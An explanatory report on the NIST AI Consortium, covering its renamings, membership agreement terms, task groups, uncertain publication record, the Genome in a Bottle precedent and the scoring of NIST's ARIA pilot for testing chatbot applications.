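# Government–industry consortia for measuring AI risk: the NIST AI Consortium and public testing standards

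## What is a measurement consortium, and why would AI testing need one?

The NIST AI Consortium is a group of more than 280 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. They work with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on ways to measure the capabilities and risks of AI systems. In a measurement consortium like this one, a public laboratory and outside organisations pool knowledge and materials to develop a shared method for measuring something that each had previously measured in its own way.

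AI testing might need such a method because a result depends on the test as well as on the model. If two developers each announce that a new model is safe, one may have asked its model a list of written questions about dangerous chemistry once and counted the refusals, while the other hired chemists to spend two weeks trying to coax help out of its model. Both announcements may be honest, but a reader cannot tell from them which model is more dangerous.

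Published AI results often lack the details that would settle such a question. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the settings another tester would need to rerun it. Of some 50,000 distinct combinations of model, test and scoring measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting. The settings most often missing were the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answer is. Where developers and outside testers had both published a score for the same model on the same test, the developers had supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders about a sixth of them.

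Also, for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a score. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where different organisations had applied the same measure to the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That is a small sample, and the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement.

The settings can change a test's results. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found in 2024 that on certain tasks the way testers prompted and equipped a model changed the results much more than switching model versions did, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can therefore reflect a tester's lack of effort. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that testers often use a direct programming connection, while the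 public uses the same model through an app that may behave differently. It adds that a single accuracy figure hides inconsistency, because a model that declines a question on one run and answers it on the next can get the same score as a model that behaves the same way every time.

Many AI products have no published safety test results to compare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers' written commitments to share evaluation results also vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave these commitments scores ranging from 0% to 77%.

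### Tests, advice and rules

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. NIST's AI testing office (the center) evaluated GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so testers can run it on many models and compare the scores. One example is MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. A claim can name a benchmark and still be vague. Reuel and colleagues trace the source of a statement that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. They find that the score came from MATH-500, a smaller selection of the problems, as run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

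A *guideline* is voluntary advice on how to do something well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guideline on 24 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" means how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than without it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.

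A *consensus standard* is a document that interested parties agree on under the rules of a standards organisation. Its use is usually voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems. Private-sector bodies lead most standards development in the United States, and the consortium contributes from outside. One of its task groups is preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, a preliminary text that NIST plans to submit to the private-sector-led standards process.

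A *regulation* is legally binding. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A code of practice that accompanies the Act includes requirements on outside evaluators' access to models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a scale of access levels based on those requirements.

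These categories are easy to confuse in the United States, because NIST works on evaluations, guidelines and standards but has no power to regulate AI.

### NIST and the gap in its framework

NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, specialises in metrology, the science of measuring things so that the results are valid, comparable and of known uncertainty. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and supports the writing of standards. It cannot order a company to test an AI model or stop a company from releasing one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the same position on the department's AI testing in May 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying of a model brought in for checking, "We're not going to regulate it."

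NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework under a 2020 law as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI (House Science Committee, 2026). The framework divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0.

The consortium deals with the third of those functions, measurement. An organisation can accept that it should measure a risk and still have no agreed way to do so. In the notice that founded the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST acknowledged that putting the framework to use would require "specific improvements in our ability to evaluate and validate AI systems". It proposed to find these improvements through "a new measurement science" and invited outside organisations to help build it.

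### What members bring and what they get

NIST needs outside help to write the methods because AI companies hold the most advanced models, and much of the relevant expertise is in universities, specialist testing groups and industry. NIST cannot demand access to the models or help from the experts, so it has to ask for both. A single developer could publish an excellent test, but its competitors would still have little reason to adopt one made by a rival.

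Under the founding notice, members contribute some mixture of expertise, data, models and products. The listed expertise includes economics, psychometrics (the science of testing human abilities and traits) and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Members can also lend infrastructure or provide rooms for workshops and visiting researchers. NIST quotes founding members METR and the chip maker AMD, and MeriTalk names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as members.

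In return, NIST offers members a place to share knowledge and data, joint research under a common plan, and help transferring technology and data to one another. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract a US federal laboratory uses for joint research with an outside organisation. A company also gets an early look at methods that its customers or a regulator may one day expect it to use, which is a good reason to join and a reason for outsiders to care who the members are.

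Membership does not imply NIST's approval. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members who describe their role in public must use wording that includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Agreement among members also doesn't make a method correct. Several hundred organisations could agree on a poor test, and their results would then be comparable but of little use for judging risk.

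### An earlier case: Genome in a Bottle

NIST had used the same kind of consortium for DNA sequencing a decade earlier. A sequencing machine reads a person's DNA in fragments, and software then finds variants, the places where that person's genome differs from a reference sequence. Doctors may base a diagnosis on a variant. NIST notes that, as clinics began using the machines, studies showed that different sequencing and analysis methods could give very different variants, often at hundreds of thousands of positions. A laboratory that got an unusual result could not easily tell whether the patient or the method was the cause.

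The Genome in a Bottle Consortium, which grew out of meetings in 2011 and 2012, set out to give every laboratory the same thing to measure. Its members include NIST, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), academic groups, makers of sequencing technology and clinical laboratories. According to NCBI, the federal biotechnology information center and a participant, a principal aim was to provide a scientific foundation for regulations and professional standards in clinical sequencing, which did not require the consortium to regulate anyone itself.

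NIST prepares large batches of DNA from human cell lines, and the consortium's members sequence it with many different technologies so that one machine's errors show up against the others' results. *Extensive sequencing of seven human genomes to characterize benchmark reference materials* (2015) describes data on seven genomes from 11 technologies. The consortium then combines the data into a list of high-confidence variants and marks the regions of the genome where the list is reliable. NIST sells samples of the DNA as reference materials, the first of which was RM 8398. A laboratory can sequence a sample with its own equipment and compare its results with the published list to find errors and biases in its process, as Bio-IT World's *Genome in a Bottle Benchmark Published* (2014) explained.

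Two features of the project are relevant to AI. The first is its openness. The consortium holds public workshops, and most of its sequencing data are free for anyone to use without a waiting period. The second is that its benchmarks needed years of revision, even though they describe a physical molecule. NIST has retired several early versions and has since issued new ones that cover more difficult parts of the genome.

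AI is harder to measure than DNA in at least two respects. A given stretch of DNA in a sample has a correct reading, even if nobody has found it yet, while "how dangerous is this model?" has no single correct answer that a laboratory could certify. Publication also causes a problem for AI tests that it does not cause in quite the same way for DNA samples, because developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score then stops measuring ability. Testers therefore keep some questions private as held-out data. An AI consortium has to offer mostly procedures, definitions and ways of documenting a test, while Genome in a Bottle could also offer a physical DNA sample.

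### Two bodies and their changing names

The consortium and the center both sit within NIST, and both have dropped the word "safety" from their names, at different times.

| Date | The consortium | The center |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | NIST announces the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) | US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2024 | Launches with more than 200 members | Houses the consortium |
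| June 2025 | Keeps its name | Becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| May 2026 | Becomes the NIST AI Consortium | Keeps its name |
| Autumn 2026 | Keeps its name | Becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in joining the consortium, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* page. When NIST launched the group on 8 February 2024, it described the members as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date. When it renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026, it also revised the research scope and called for new members, changes it tied to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (NIST, 2026).

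Lutnick gave the center its second name and, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), presented the change as a turn away from regulation and towards innovation. The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The press was using the new name by 12 October, for instance in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's current list of the center's duties matches the Commerce Department's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The consortium still has "AI" in its title, although NIST now asks applicants for expertise in "super intelligence metrology".

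The consortium and the center do different jobs, though their shared history makes them easy to confuse. The consortium brings hundreds of organisations together under research agreements to develop methods that anyone might use. The center examines particular models, focusing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It makes separate voluntary agreements with individual developers to do this, and it also assesses foreign models. OpenAI's membership of the consortium, for example, is not evidence that NIST has tested an OpenAI model or found one safe.

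## What does a company agree to when it joins the NIST AI Consortium?

A company that joins the consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). It agrees to pay a small fee, contribute work, hold back joint results until NIST publishes them, and let anyone use the resulting inventions. It does not agree to hand over a model for government testing.

Those terms come from the agreement NIST wrote in 2023. Existing members had to sign NIST's amendment to it in 2026, but no public copy of the amendment appears to exist. NIST has publicly quoted only one passage, about what members may say about the consortium, in a July 2026 FAQ. The amendment may also have changed other terms.

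### From letter to working member

A company starts by sending NIST a letter of interest, through a web form, by email or on paper. The letter must give an address, a contact person, the role the company would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services, data or other technical capabilities it would use. The web form also asks for a project team and a principal investigator, who will be NIST's main contact for research. An applicant that has not picked a team can type "UNKNOWN". NIST estimates that all this takes about five minutes. NIST does not treat anything in a letter as proprietary, so the company should leave out its trade secrets.

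NIST asked for expertise in 17 fields in its 2023 founding notice and lists 11 on its current application page. It has removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming, human-AI teaming and "socio-technical methodologies" (ways of studying a system together with the people who use it), and added security vulnerabilities.

Some of those cuts date from March 2025, when NIST sent the center's research partners a revised agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired article, the revision dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content and tracking its origin. Authenticating digital content is again among the focus areas, according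 to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the May 2026 notice that renamed the consortium. The testing company would easily fit the current list, which still includes methods for testing and evaluation. A group that specialises in fairness could probably apply under the same heading, though it would have to describe its work in other terms.

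NIST gave organisations 75 days to apply in the first round, which closed on 15 January 2024. It then stopped accepting letters, and the June 2025 update of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) still described the consortium as closed to new ones. Since May 2026, NIST has accepted letters continuously. It expects to review them about twice a year, so a company that misses one review may wait months for the next.

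NIST takes applicants with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, so a company does not have to show it is better than other applicants. NIST does screen and verify every applicant under internal procedures before inviting it to sign the contract. It has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell why a particular applicant failed. NIST received far more letters in the first round than it gained members. Failed screening could explain part of that gap, but so could incomplete letters and applicants who lost interest after reading the contract.

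If the company passes, NIST sends it the CRADA. Whoever signs, including a principal investigator, must have the legal authority to bind the company. The agreement must also name everyone who will take part, including people who help informally or briefly and those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. A newly hired tester cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming the tester. In July 2026 NIST added that it would issue these staffing amendments only after finishing the current round of amendments for all members. Naming everyone lets NIST know exactly who has access to shared material, but it is a nuisance for a university laboratory whose students change every term.

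The company can then start work. The consortium has six task groups, on subjects ranging from documentation templates to chemical and biological security. NIST can use the answers on the web form to help place a new member, but it has published no rule for assigning members to groups. It gives the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members, so an applicant commits itself before seeing the list. NIST also does not guarantee that it will use what a member offers.

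### Who can and cannot join

NIST encourages organisations outside the United States to apply and screens them the same way as American ones. Its member list, updated in October 2026, includes Queen Mary University of London, the University of Genoa and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS.

Other federal agencies cannot sign a CRADA, because the law requires a non-federal partner, but NIST can choose to admit them under a separate kind of agreement. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the only federal agency on the October 2026 list, presumably joined this way. NIST (2024) also included the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs federal health insurance programmes, in the consortium's first member list. State governments can sign CRADAs, and the Kansas information technology office appears on both lists.

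Individuals cannot join the consortium. To take part, an independent researcher would need a university, company or other legal entity to join and name the researcher in its agreement.

Organisations that were already members in 2026 did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign the amendment. The October 2026 list has about 190 entries, including a few duplicates, compared with the earlier figure of more than 280. NIST does not explain the difference. It may have removed members that had not signed, or some may have left. Names missing since the first list include Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and two civil society groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Data & Society Research Institute. Oracle, Lockheed Martin and SpaceXAI are on the October list but were not on the first.

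### Money, work and control

Under the 2023 agreement, each member pays $1,000 a year. If all 280 members had paid, NIST would have collected about $280,000 a year, which would not employ many people. The fee probably does more to deter organisations that only want their name on a list than to fund staff. PolicyRisk describes joining under the 2026 notice as free. That may be a mistake in an automated summary, or NIST may have dropped the fee.

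Labour costs a member far more. The agreement obliges members to contribute work, and NIST cannot pay them for it, because the law lets a federal laboratory provide its partners under a CRADA with staff, facilities and equipment but not funds. The terms are the same for everyone, but a large AI developer can spare a salaried specialist for one day a week, while a small civil rights group has to raise the money for that day or miss the meetings. This is one way that companies could gain more say than other members in the methods.

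Steering committees guide the consortium's work, but the NIST manager has final authority. The manager could refuse a test favoured by several developers on a committee whose models happened to pass it easily, and can settle disputes between rivals that would otherwise drag on. But members lose control over what becomes of their work. A university team might spend a year on measures of fairness and then find that NIST wanted something else. NIST warns applicants that the consortium's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities", and the revisions of 2025 and 2026 show that this can happen quickly.

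A member can leave on 30 days' notice. That makes joining easier for a cautious legal department to accept, but it also lets a leading developer leave during a dispute over a test and take its experts with it. The 2023 agreement ends in January 2029, five years after the consortium began work. NIST expected activity to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, so the relaunched task groups have less than two and a half years unless the amendment extends the term.

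### Secrets, results and inventions

If a shared method fails when the testing company tries it on its own product, the company's engineers may have to describe how the product works in order to explain the failure to the task group. The 2023 agreement has terms for such proprietary information, and the federal law on CRADAs forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it gets from a partner. The company therefore has much better protection after it signs than it had when it sent its letter.

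That law restrains the government, but the company may worry more about the other members. A contract cannot make a competitor's engineer forget a useful detail heard in a meeting. A careful company will therefore share the method but keep product details to itself.

The agreement also bars members from releasing joint results before NIST publishes them collectively. If five members run the same test on their own systems, for example, two that score well cannot announce their scores early. Members have 30 days to review the results before publication, which lets each of them check for errors and trade secrets. Because the NIST manager has final authority, a member that dislikes the results can presumably object to them but not veto them.

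The delay hurts academics, who build careers on publishing, and anyone outside the consortium who could use the findings. The 30-day review is the last step, and the wait before it could be much longer. If NIST does not publish, a joint finding that a widely used test is unreliable could stay among the members. The AI consortium has so far been less open than Genome in a Bottle. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

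Members put inventions from joint work in the public domain, where anyone can use them without a licence. Under an ordinary CRADA, the outside partner can usually get an exclusive licence, within an agreed field of use, to inventions made by the laboratory's staff. The stricter rule makes sense for a shared test. If a company could patent a scoring method that later became part of a standard, it could charge competitors for following the standard or refuse to let them. But members also lose the chance to profit from a patent, which gives them a reason to develop their most valuable ideas outside the consortium.

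### Tests that the consortium leaves to others

Under clause 4.6 of the 2023 agreement, the consortium's work does not include tests of specific models that raise national security concerns. For example, members can work together on a general procedure for measuring whether an AI system gives dangerous help with biology, but they cannot run that procedure on a developer's unreleased model as part of the consortium.

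Such a test needs a separate agreement. In August 2024 the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the center to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. Both companies had been listed as consortium members since February of that year.

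The separation makes sense because a finding that a model can help with an attack is sensitive for the developer and possibly for the country. A group that includes the developer's competitors and foreign organisations is a poor place to discuss it. But it also means that the people who write the methods may not learn how well those methods work on the models where a mistake would matter most, unless the center or the developers tell them.

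The May 2026 notice provides for separate groups in which NIST and eligible members could do research related to national security, according to PolicyRisk. NIST alone would decide who takes part, and participants would have to meet extra requirements on risk management and research security. NIST postponed setting the requirements for classified work until after the launch. It is unclear whether such a group could test a particular model or only develop methods, because that depends on whether the amended agreement keeps clause 4.6.

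### What members can say in public

The amended CRADA gives members a fixed text for public statements about the consortium. The text identifies the member as a collaborator, describes the consortium's purpose in one sentence, includes the disclaimer about commercial products, and refers readers to the two official notices. In the July 2026 FAQ, NIST adds, "Any further public statements should not be made." It promises "appropriate action" against members that go beyond the text but does not specify the action.

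The FAQ gives this answer to a question about LinkedIn, where a member might want to write that it is excited to have joined. Under the rule, the testing company would have to post the approved text without adding that it is excited. It can also reshare consortium news, but only if NIST published it first.

A member that plans an opinion article or another "external piece" has to send NIST the draft. The consortium's staff and NIST's public affairs office then review and clear it together. The FAQ does not define which pieces need clearance, so a cautious legal department might send NIST everything. The rule may cover only articles about the consortium, which fits better with the rest of the FAQ. If it covered any article about AI policy, it would be a heavy burden for a member such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that often comments on government actions.

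NIST has an understandable reason for a fixed text. Companies like to advertise connections with government laboratories, and a customer could easily take "member of the NIST AI Consortium" to mean that NIST had checked the product. The disclaimer addresses that problem, but the rule against further statements goes well beyond it by restricting criticism as well as promotion. Under the rule's plain wording, a member that believes its task group is about to recommend a bad test cannot say so publicly without NIST's permission.

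In the founding notice, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent and provide a hub" for interested parties. The current application page repeats the sentence almost word for word but omits "open and transparent". The older FAQ page repeated the promise and had no rule on public statements. NIST also published members' comments on the launch, including one from Elizabeth Barnes, the chief executive of METR, who called it "a great step towards empirical risk-mitigation and analysis". Under the 2026 rule, METR would need clearance to make a comment like that on its own website.

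The official description of the work has also changed, from "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" in the founding notice to "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Members must now use the new phrase, even if they joined because of safety.

### Methods are easier to share than findings

These terms suit organisations that want to pool methods. If two developers score refusals differently, their specialists can compare procedures in a task group and try to agree on a common one. If they can't agree, the NIST manager can decide. Neither developer can patent the result, and neither has to reveal much about its models, because a scoring rule can be useful to others even if they know nothing about the system it was first used on.

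Sharing an unreleased model is much harder. A developer that brought one to a task group would be showing it to competitors, and if the test raised national security concerns, it would have to move elsewhere anyway under clause 4.6. The developer therefore has strong reasons to deal with the center directly.

Companies are also likely to keep embarrassing results to themselves. Applicants propose in their letters what data and models they will bring, so a company can offer its testing procedures and leave out a case where its own model failed them. The hold on publication might persuade some companies to be more candid, because a rival cannot rush to announce their failure. But they would still have to tell that rival about it and accept that NIST may eventually publish the result.

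## What has the consortium worked on, and what has it produced?

The consortium has had two research programmes. NIST planned the first in 2023 around the safety of generative AI, and members presented some results from it in December 2024. In May 2026 NIST replaced it with six task groups, which it expected to start work in August. NIST has published much on the same subjects, but it is hard to tell how much of this work came from consortium members.

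### The five working groups

NIST listed nine planned efforts in the consortium's founding notice. The consortium then divided its work among five working groups, which match those efforts only roughly.

The group on generative AI risk management studied how organisations could apply NIST's risk framework to systems that produce text, images or other content. The synthetic content group worked on guidance and tools for authenticating digital material, such as ways to tell whether a camera or a model produced a photograph. The capability evaluations group was to deliver guidance and benchmarks for testing what AI systems can do, especially what could cause harm. The red-teaming group was to develop guidance, methods and skills for red-teaming. The safety and security group covered secure development, especially of "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could also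 help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

Three of the nine efforts had no obvious group: criteria for workforce skills, research on how people make sense of AI, and guidance on how the companies that build, adapt and use a system depend on one another.

Members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage generative AI risks. They also presented research on testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment of how hard it is to prevent misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

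This is the best public evidence of what members did under the first programme, but NIST named the topics without giving the findings. On chemistry and biology, for example, it mentioned "key takeaways" about capability assessment, threat modelling (working out who might do harm and by what steps) and evaluation methods, but did not say what they were.

### The six task groups

NIST announced the new groups on 29 May 2026. It gave no delivery dates for any of them.

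| Task group | What it works from | What it is meant to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Testing zero draft | Stakeholders' input on a preliminary standard | Tools for deciding whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | People's judgements of how AI systems behave | A toolkit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA testing programme |
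| Evaluation and measurement methods | Input from organisations of different types, sectors and roles | A prioritised account of the gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation science |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Joint work with IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies | Solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
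| Documentation cards | Existing good practice and community input | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Members' emerging approaches to measurement | Shared insights |

Some groups' progress is easier for outsiders to check than others'. Anyone will be able to see whether the documentation group publishes usable templates, but the chemical and biological group could meet its stated aim entirely in private.

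Several of the groups assign members to work that was already under way. NIST had been running ARIA since 2024. In March, in slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) reported that it had already released outlines of two zero drafts for comment, one on testing and one on documenting datasets and models. IARPA had its own BENGAL programme, and the chemical and biological group restarts an earlier one. Building on existing work lets the groups start faster, but it will also make the consortium's contribution harder to identify later, because most of a finished template's content might come from the outline that NIST released before the group existed.

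### What NIST dropped, kept and added

Red teaming, synthetic content, and safety and security were among the original five subjects but no longer have their own groups. However, red teaming is one of the three kinds of testing in ARIA, and vulnerability to attack is part of BENGAL. PolicyRisk's summary of the May 2026 notice lists cybersecurity and authenticating digital content among the focus areas. The planned work on how AI companies and their customers depend on one another has no clear successor.

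The consortium's work on capability testing and on chemical and biological risks has carried over most directly. NIST said in its July 2026 FAQ that "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue".

The new material is mostly about standards and adoption. Besides the zero draft and the documentation templates, PolicyRisk lists healthcare, energy, agriculture, law enforcement, communication and high-security data centres as focus areas. NIST also wants the consortium to invest in "AI-enabled science" and to promote the use of American AI technology. Promoting that technology can conflict with measuring its risks, because a test that finds a serious flaw in an American model would hurt sales, at least in the short run.

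NIST's wording has changed more than its list of subjects. In 2023, NIST gave four purposes for expanding its measurement work through the consortium: managing AI's risks, protecting the public and the planet, reducing market uncertainty, and encouraging innovation. In the 2026 announcement, NIST deputy director Craig Burkhardt used almost the same sentence but kept only the purpose of encouraging innovation.

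The research goals changed in the same way. As late as March 2025, NIST planned to prioritize research that would improve understanding of AI's effects on society and the economy. In a later version of the page, NIST prioritizes research and evaluation approaches "that promote the development and use of AI". NIST also dropped its statement that the consortium's techniques were particularly for the most advanced systems. This could matter a good deal for safety, because those systems are the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has measured yet.

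The vocabulary began to change more than a year before the renaming, when the revised agreement of March 2025 reportedly dropped "AI safety" and related terms. A few weeks later, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. She asked how Republican priorities might shape the way NIST studies and evaluates AI, and noted that tension between science and politics was not new at NIST.

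NIST presents the 2026 changes as an expansion, saying the new name reflects the group's "newly expanded goals". It links the programme to a 2020 law on AI research, a January 2025 executive order, the AI Action Plan and its own strategy for American technology leadership. Through that strategy, NIST aims to work with US industry to move important technologies from development to adoption faster.

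FedScoop read the changes as part of a "trend away from safety" under Trump, and MeriTalk noted that the center had dropped "safety" from its name a year earlier. The revised purposes and goals support that reading more strongly than the task groups do, since a company worried about dangerous models could still find useful work in at least three of the groups. NIST has also applied the new vocabulary inconsistently. Under the AI Action Plan, it was to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, yet misinformation is among the problems the BENGAL group is supposed to solve for intelligence analysts.

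### Which publications came from the consortium?

NIST published three well-known documents on the working groups' subjects while those groups were active. All three are less closely connected to the consortium than their subjects suggest.

The generative AI profile, AI 600-1, applies NIST's risk framework to generative systems. In the draft, NIST credits feedback from the public and from its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open online group it had set up before the consortium existed. Some consortium members also gave feedback. Murray's *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI* made suggestions on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that belonged to the consortium, but it was a public comment, which the centre could have submitted without joining. The members' documented contribution came later, in a reporting template presented in December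 2024 and designed for use with the finished profile.

AI 100-4, published in November 2024, surveys technical ways to label, trace and detect synthetic content, such as watermarks and records of a file's origin. The synthetic content group was working on the same problem at the time, so its members may well have contributed. NIST has not published the group's records, so outsiders cannot tell which passages, if any, came from them.

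The misuse-risk guidance, AI 800-1, advises developers on how to judge and reduce the chance that someone will use their models to do serious harm. NIST announced the first draft in July 2024 as guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called. The consortium existed to support the institute, and the chemical, biological and safeguards work that members presented that December covers much of the same ground. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the consortium contributed to the guidance. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed three other documents in the same series as its guidelines on AI evaluation, but not AI 800-1, which may mean it was no longer a priority.

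The fact that the consortium had a working group on each subject is therefore not enough to credit it with these documents. Members may still have contributed, since staff at a member company could have spent months explaining their methods to NIST's authors without any public record of it.

### The ARIA pilot

One of the new task groups is supposed to provide tools for NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). The programme's pilot shows in detail what NIST wants to measure and how difficult that is, even with harmless topics.

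In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, says the program uses "realistic scenarios and multiple testers" to account for the different contexts in which people use AI. ARIA tests finished applications, such as chatbots, as well as the responses of the models inside them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

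The full report (NIST, 2025) describes three scenarios. In "TV Spoilers", an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In "Meal Planner", it had to respect a user's diet and preferences, which represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. In "Pathfinder", it had to give accurate travel advice, because AI systems can confidently state falsehoods.

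NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- In model testing, it used a fixed script. The one for Meal Planner had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests to allow for a nut allergy and for a patient with coeliac disease.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to describe a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.
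- In field testing, people used the application as they might at home, until they felt they had the information they needed.

In most tests of this kind, a chatbot fails only if it releases forbidden content, but in ARIA it also fails if it withholds permitted content. A chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would therefore fail, even though it would never reveal a spoiler.

Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into its Contextual Robustness Index, a score from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. Answers to single questions feed into scores for annotators and for users, which feed into a score for each kind of testing and then into an overall score.

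NIST published three worked examples, each for a different application and scenario, and warned against comparing them with one another. Differences within each example are more informative:

| Example | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Application B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Application C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

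In every case the overall score equals the worst of the three results. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore came entirely from the eight scripted prompts, although it did much better with human testers. Its three results average about 4.2. Taking the worst result is reasonable if the aim is to avoid missing a problem, but a company would want to know that the rule put its score about two points above the average.

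The examples measure validity and reliability, so they use "risk" in an unusual sense that includes an application's failure to do its job. In the television example, users gave the application a zero for revealing spoilers, the best possible score, but rated it only at the midpoint of the scale for how helpful, complete and satisfying its information was. Those middling ratings raised its field-testing score, which became its overall score, so the 4.29 should not be read as a measure of danger.

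The annotators also had trouble applying the rules. They were asked whether an application had violated a guardrail, one of the limits set for its scenario. In 111 of the 741 answers NIST recorded (15%), the annotator could not tell. Of the definite answers, 29% reported a violation. The share was 18% in a smaller set that NIST labels "calibrated", which usually means that the annotators had first agreed on how to apply a question. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the gap does not show how much calibration changed the answers. Judging whether an answer gives real help with a biological weapon would be harder than answering these questions about recipes and sitcoms.

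NIST published the example scores without margins of error and said it was still working on how to capture uncertainty. It also chose which questions to count towards the index only after testing, though it plans to do this at the design stage in future. Both shortcuts are reasonable in a pilot but would be serious faults in a test that a company had to pass. Without margins of error, nobody could tell whether a score of 3.5 was really worse than one of 2.9, and the tester could choose which questions counted after seeing the answers.

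Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), all NIST staff or associates, wrote *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*. One associate, Rumman Chowdhury, co-founded Humane Intelligence, a founding member of the consortium, but the plan gives only her NIST affiliation. In *AI Evaluations*, an early overview of ARIA, NIST promised to develop the metrics with the programme's researchers and participants. Five organisations submitted applications to be tested, but it is not clear whether any of them did so as consortium members.

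### The quiet period and the restart

The consortium seems to have done little between early 2025 and the summer of 2026. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) discussed the possible gutting of the center that then housed the consortium, and noted that this would conflict with Lutnick's praise for NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. At the December 2024 plenary, NIST had expected to open applications for new members during 2025, but it did not do so until May 2026. FedScoop described the consortium's renaming that month as the first news of it "in some time".

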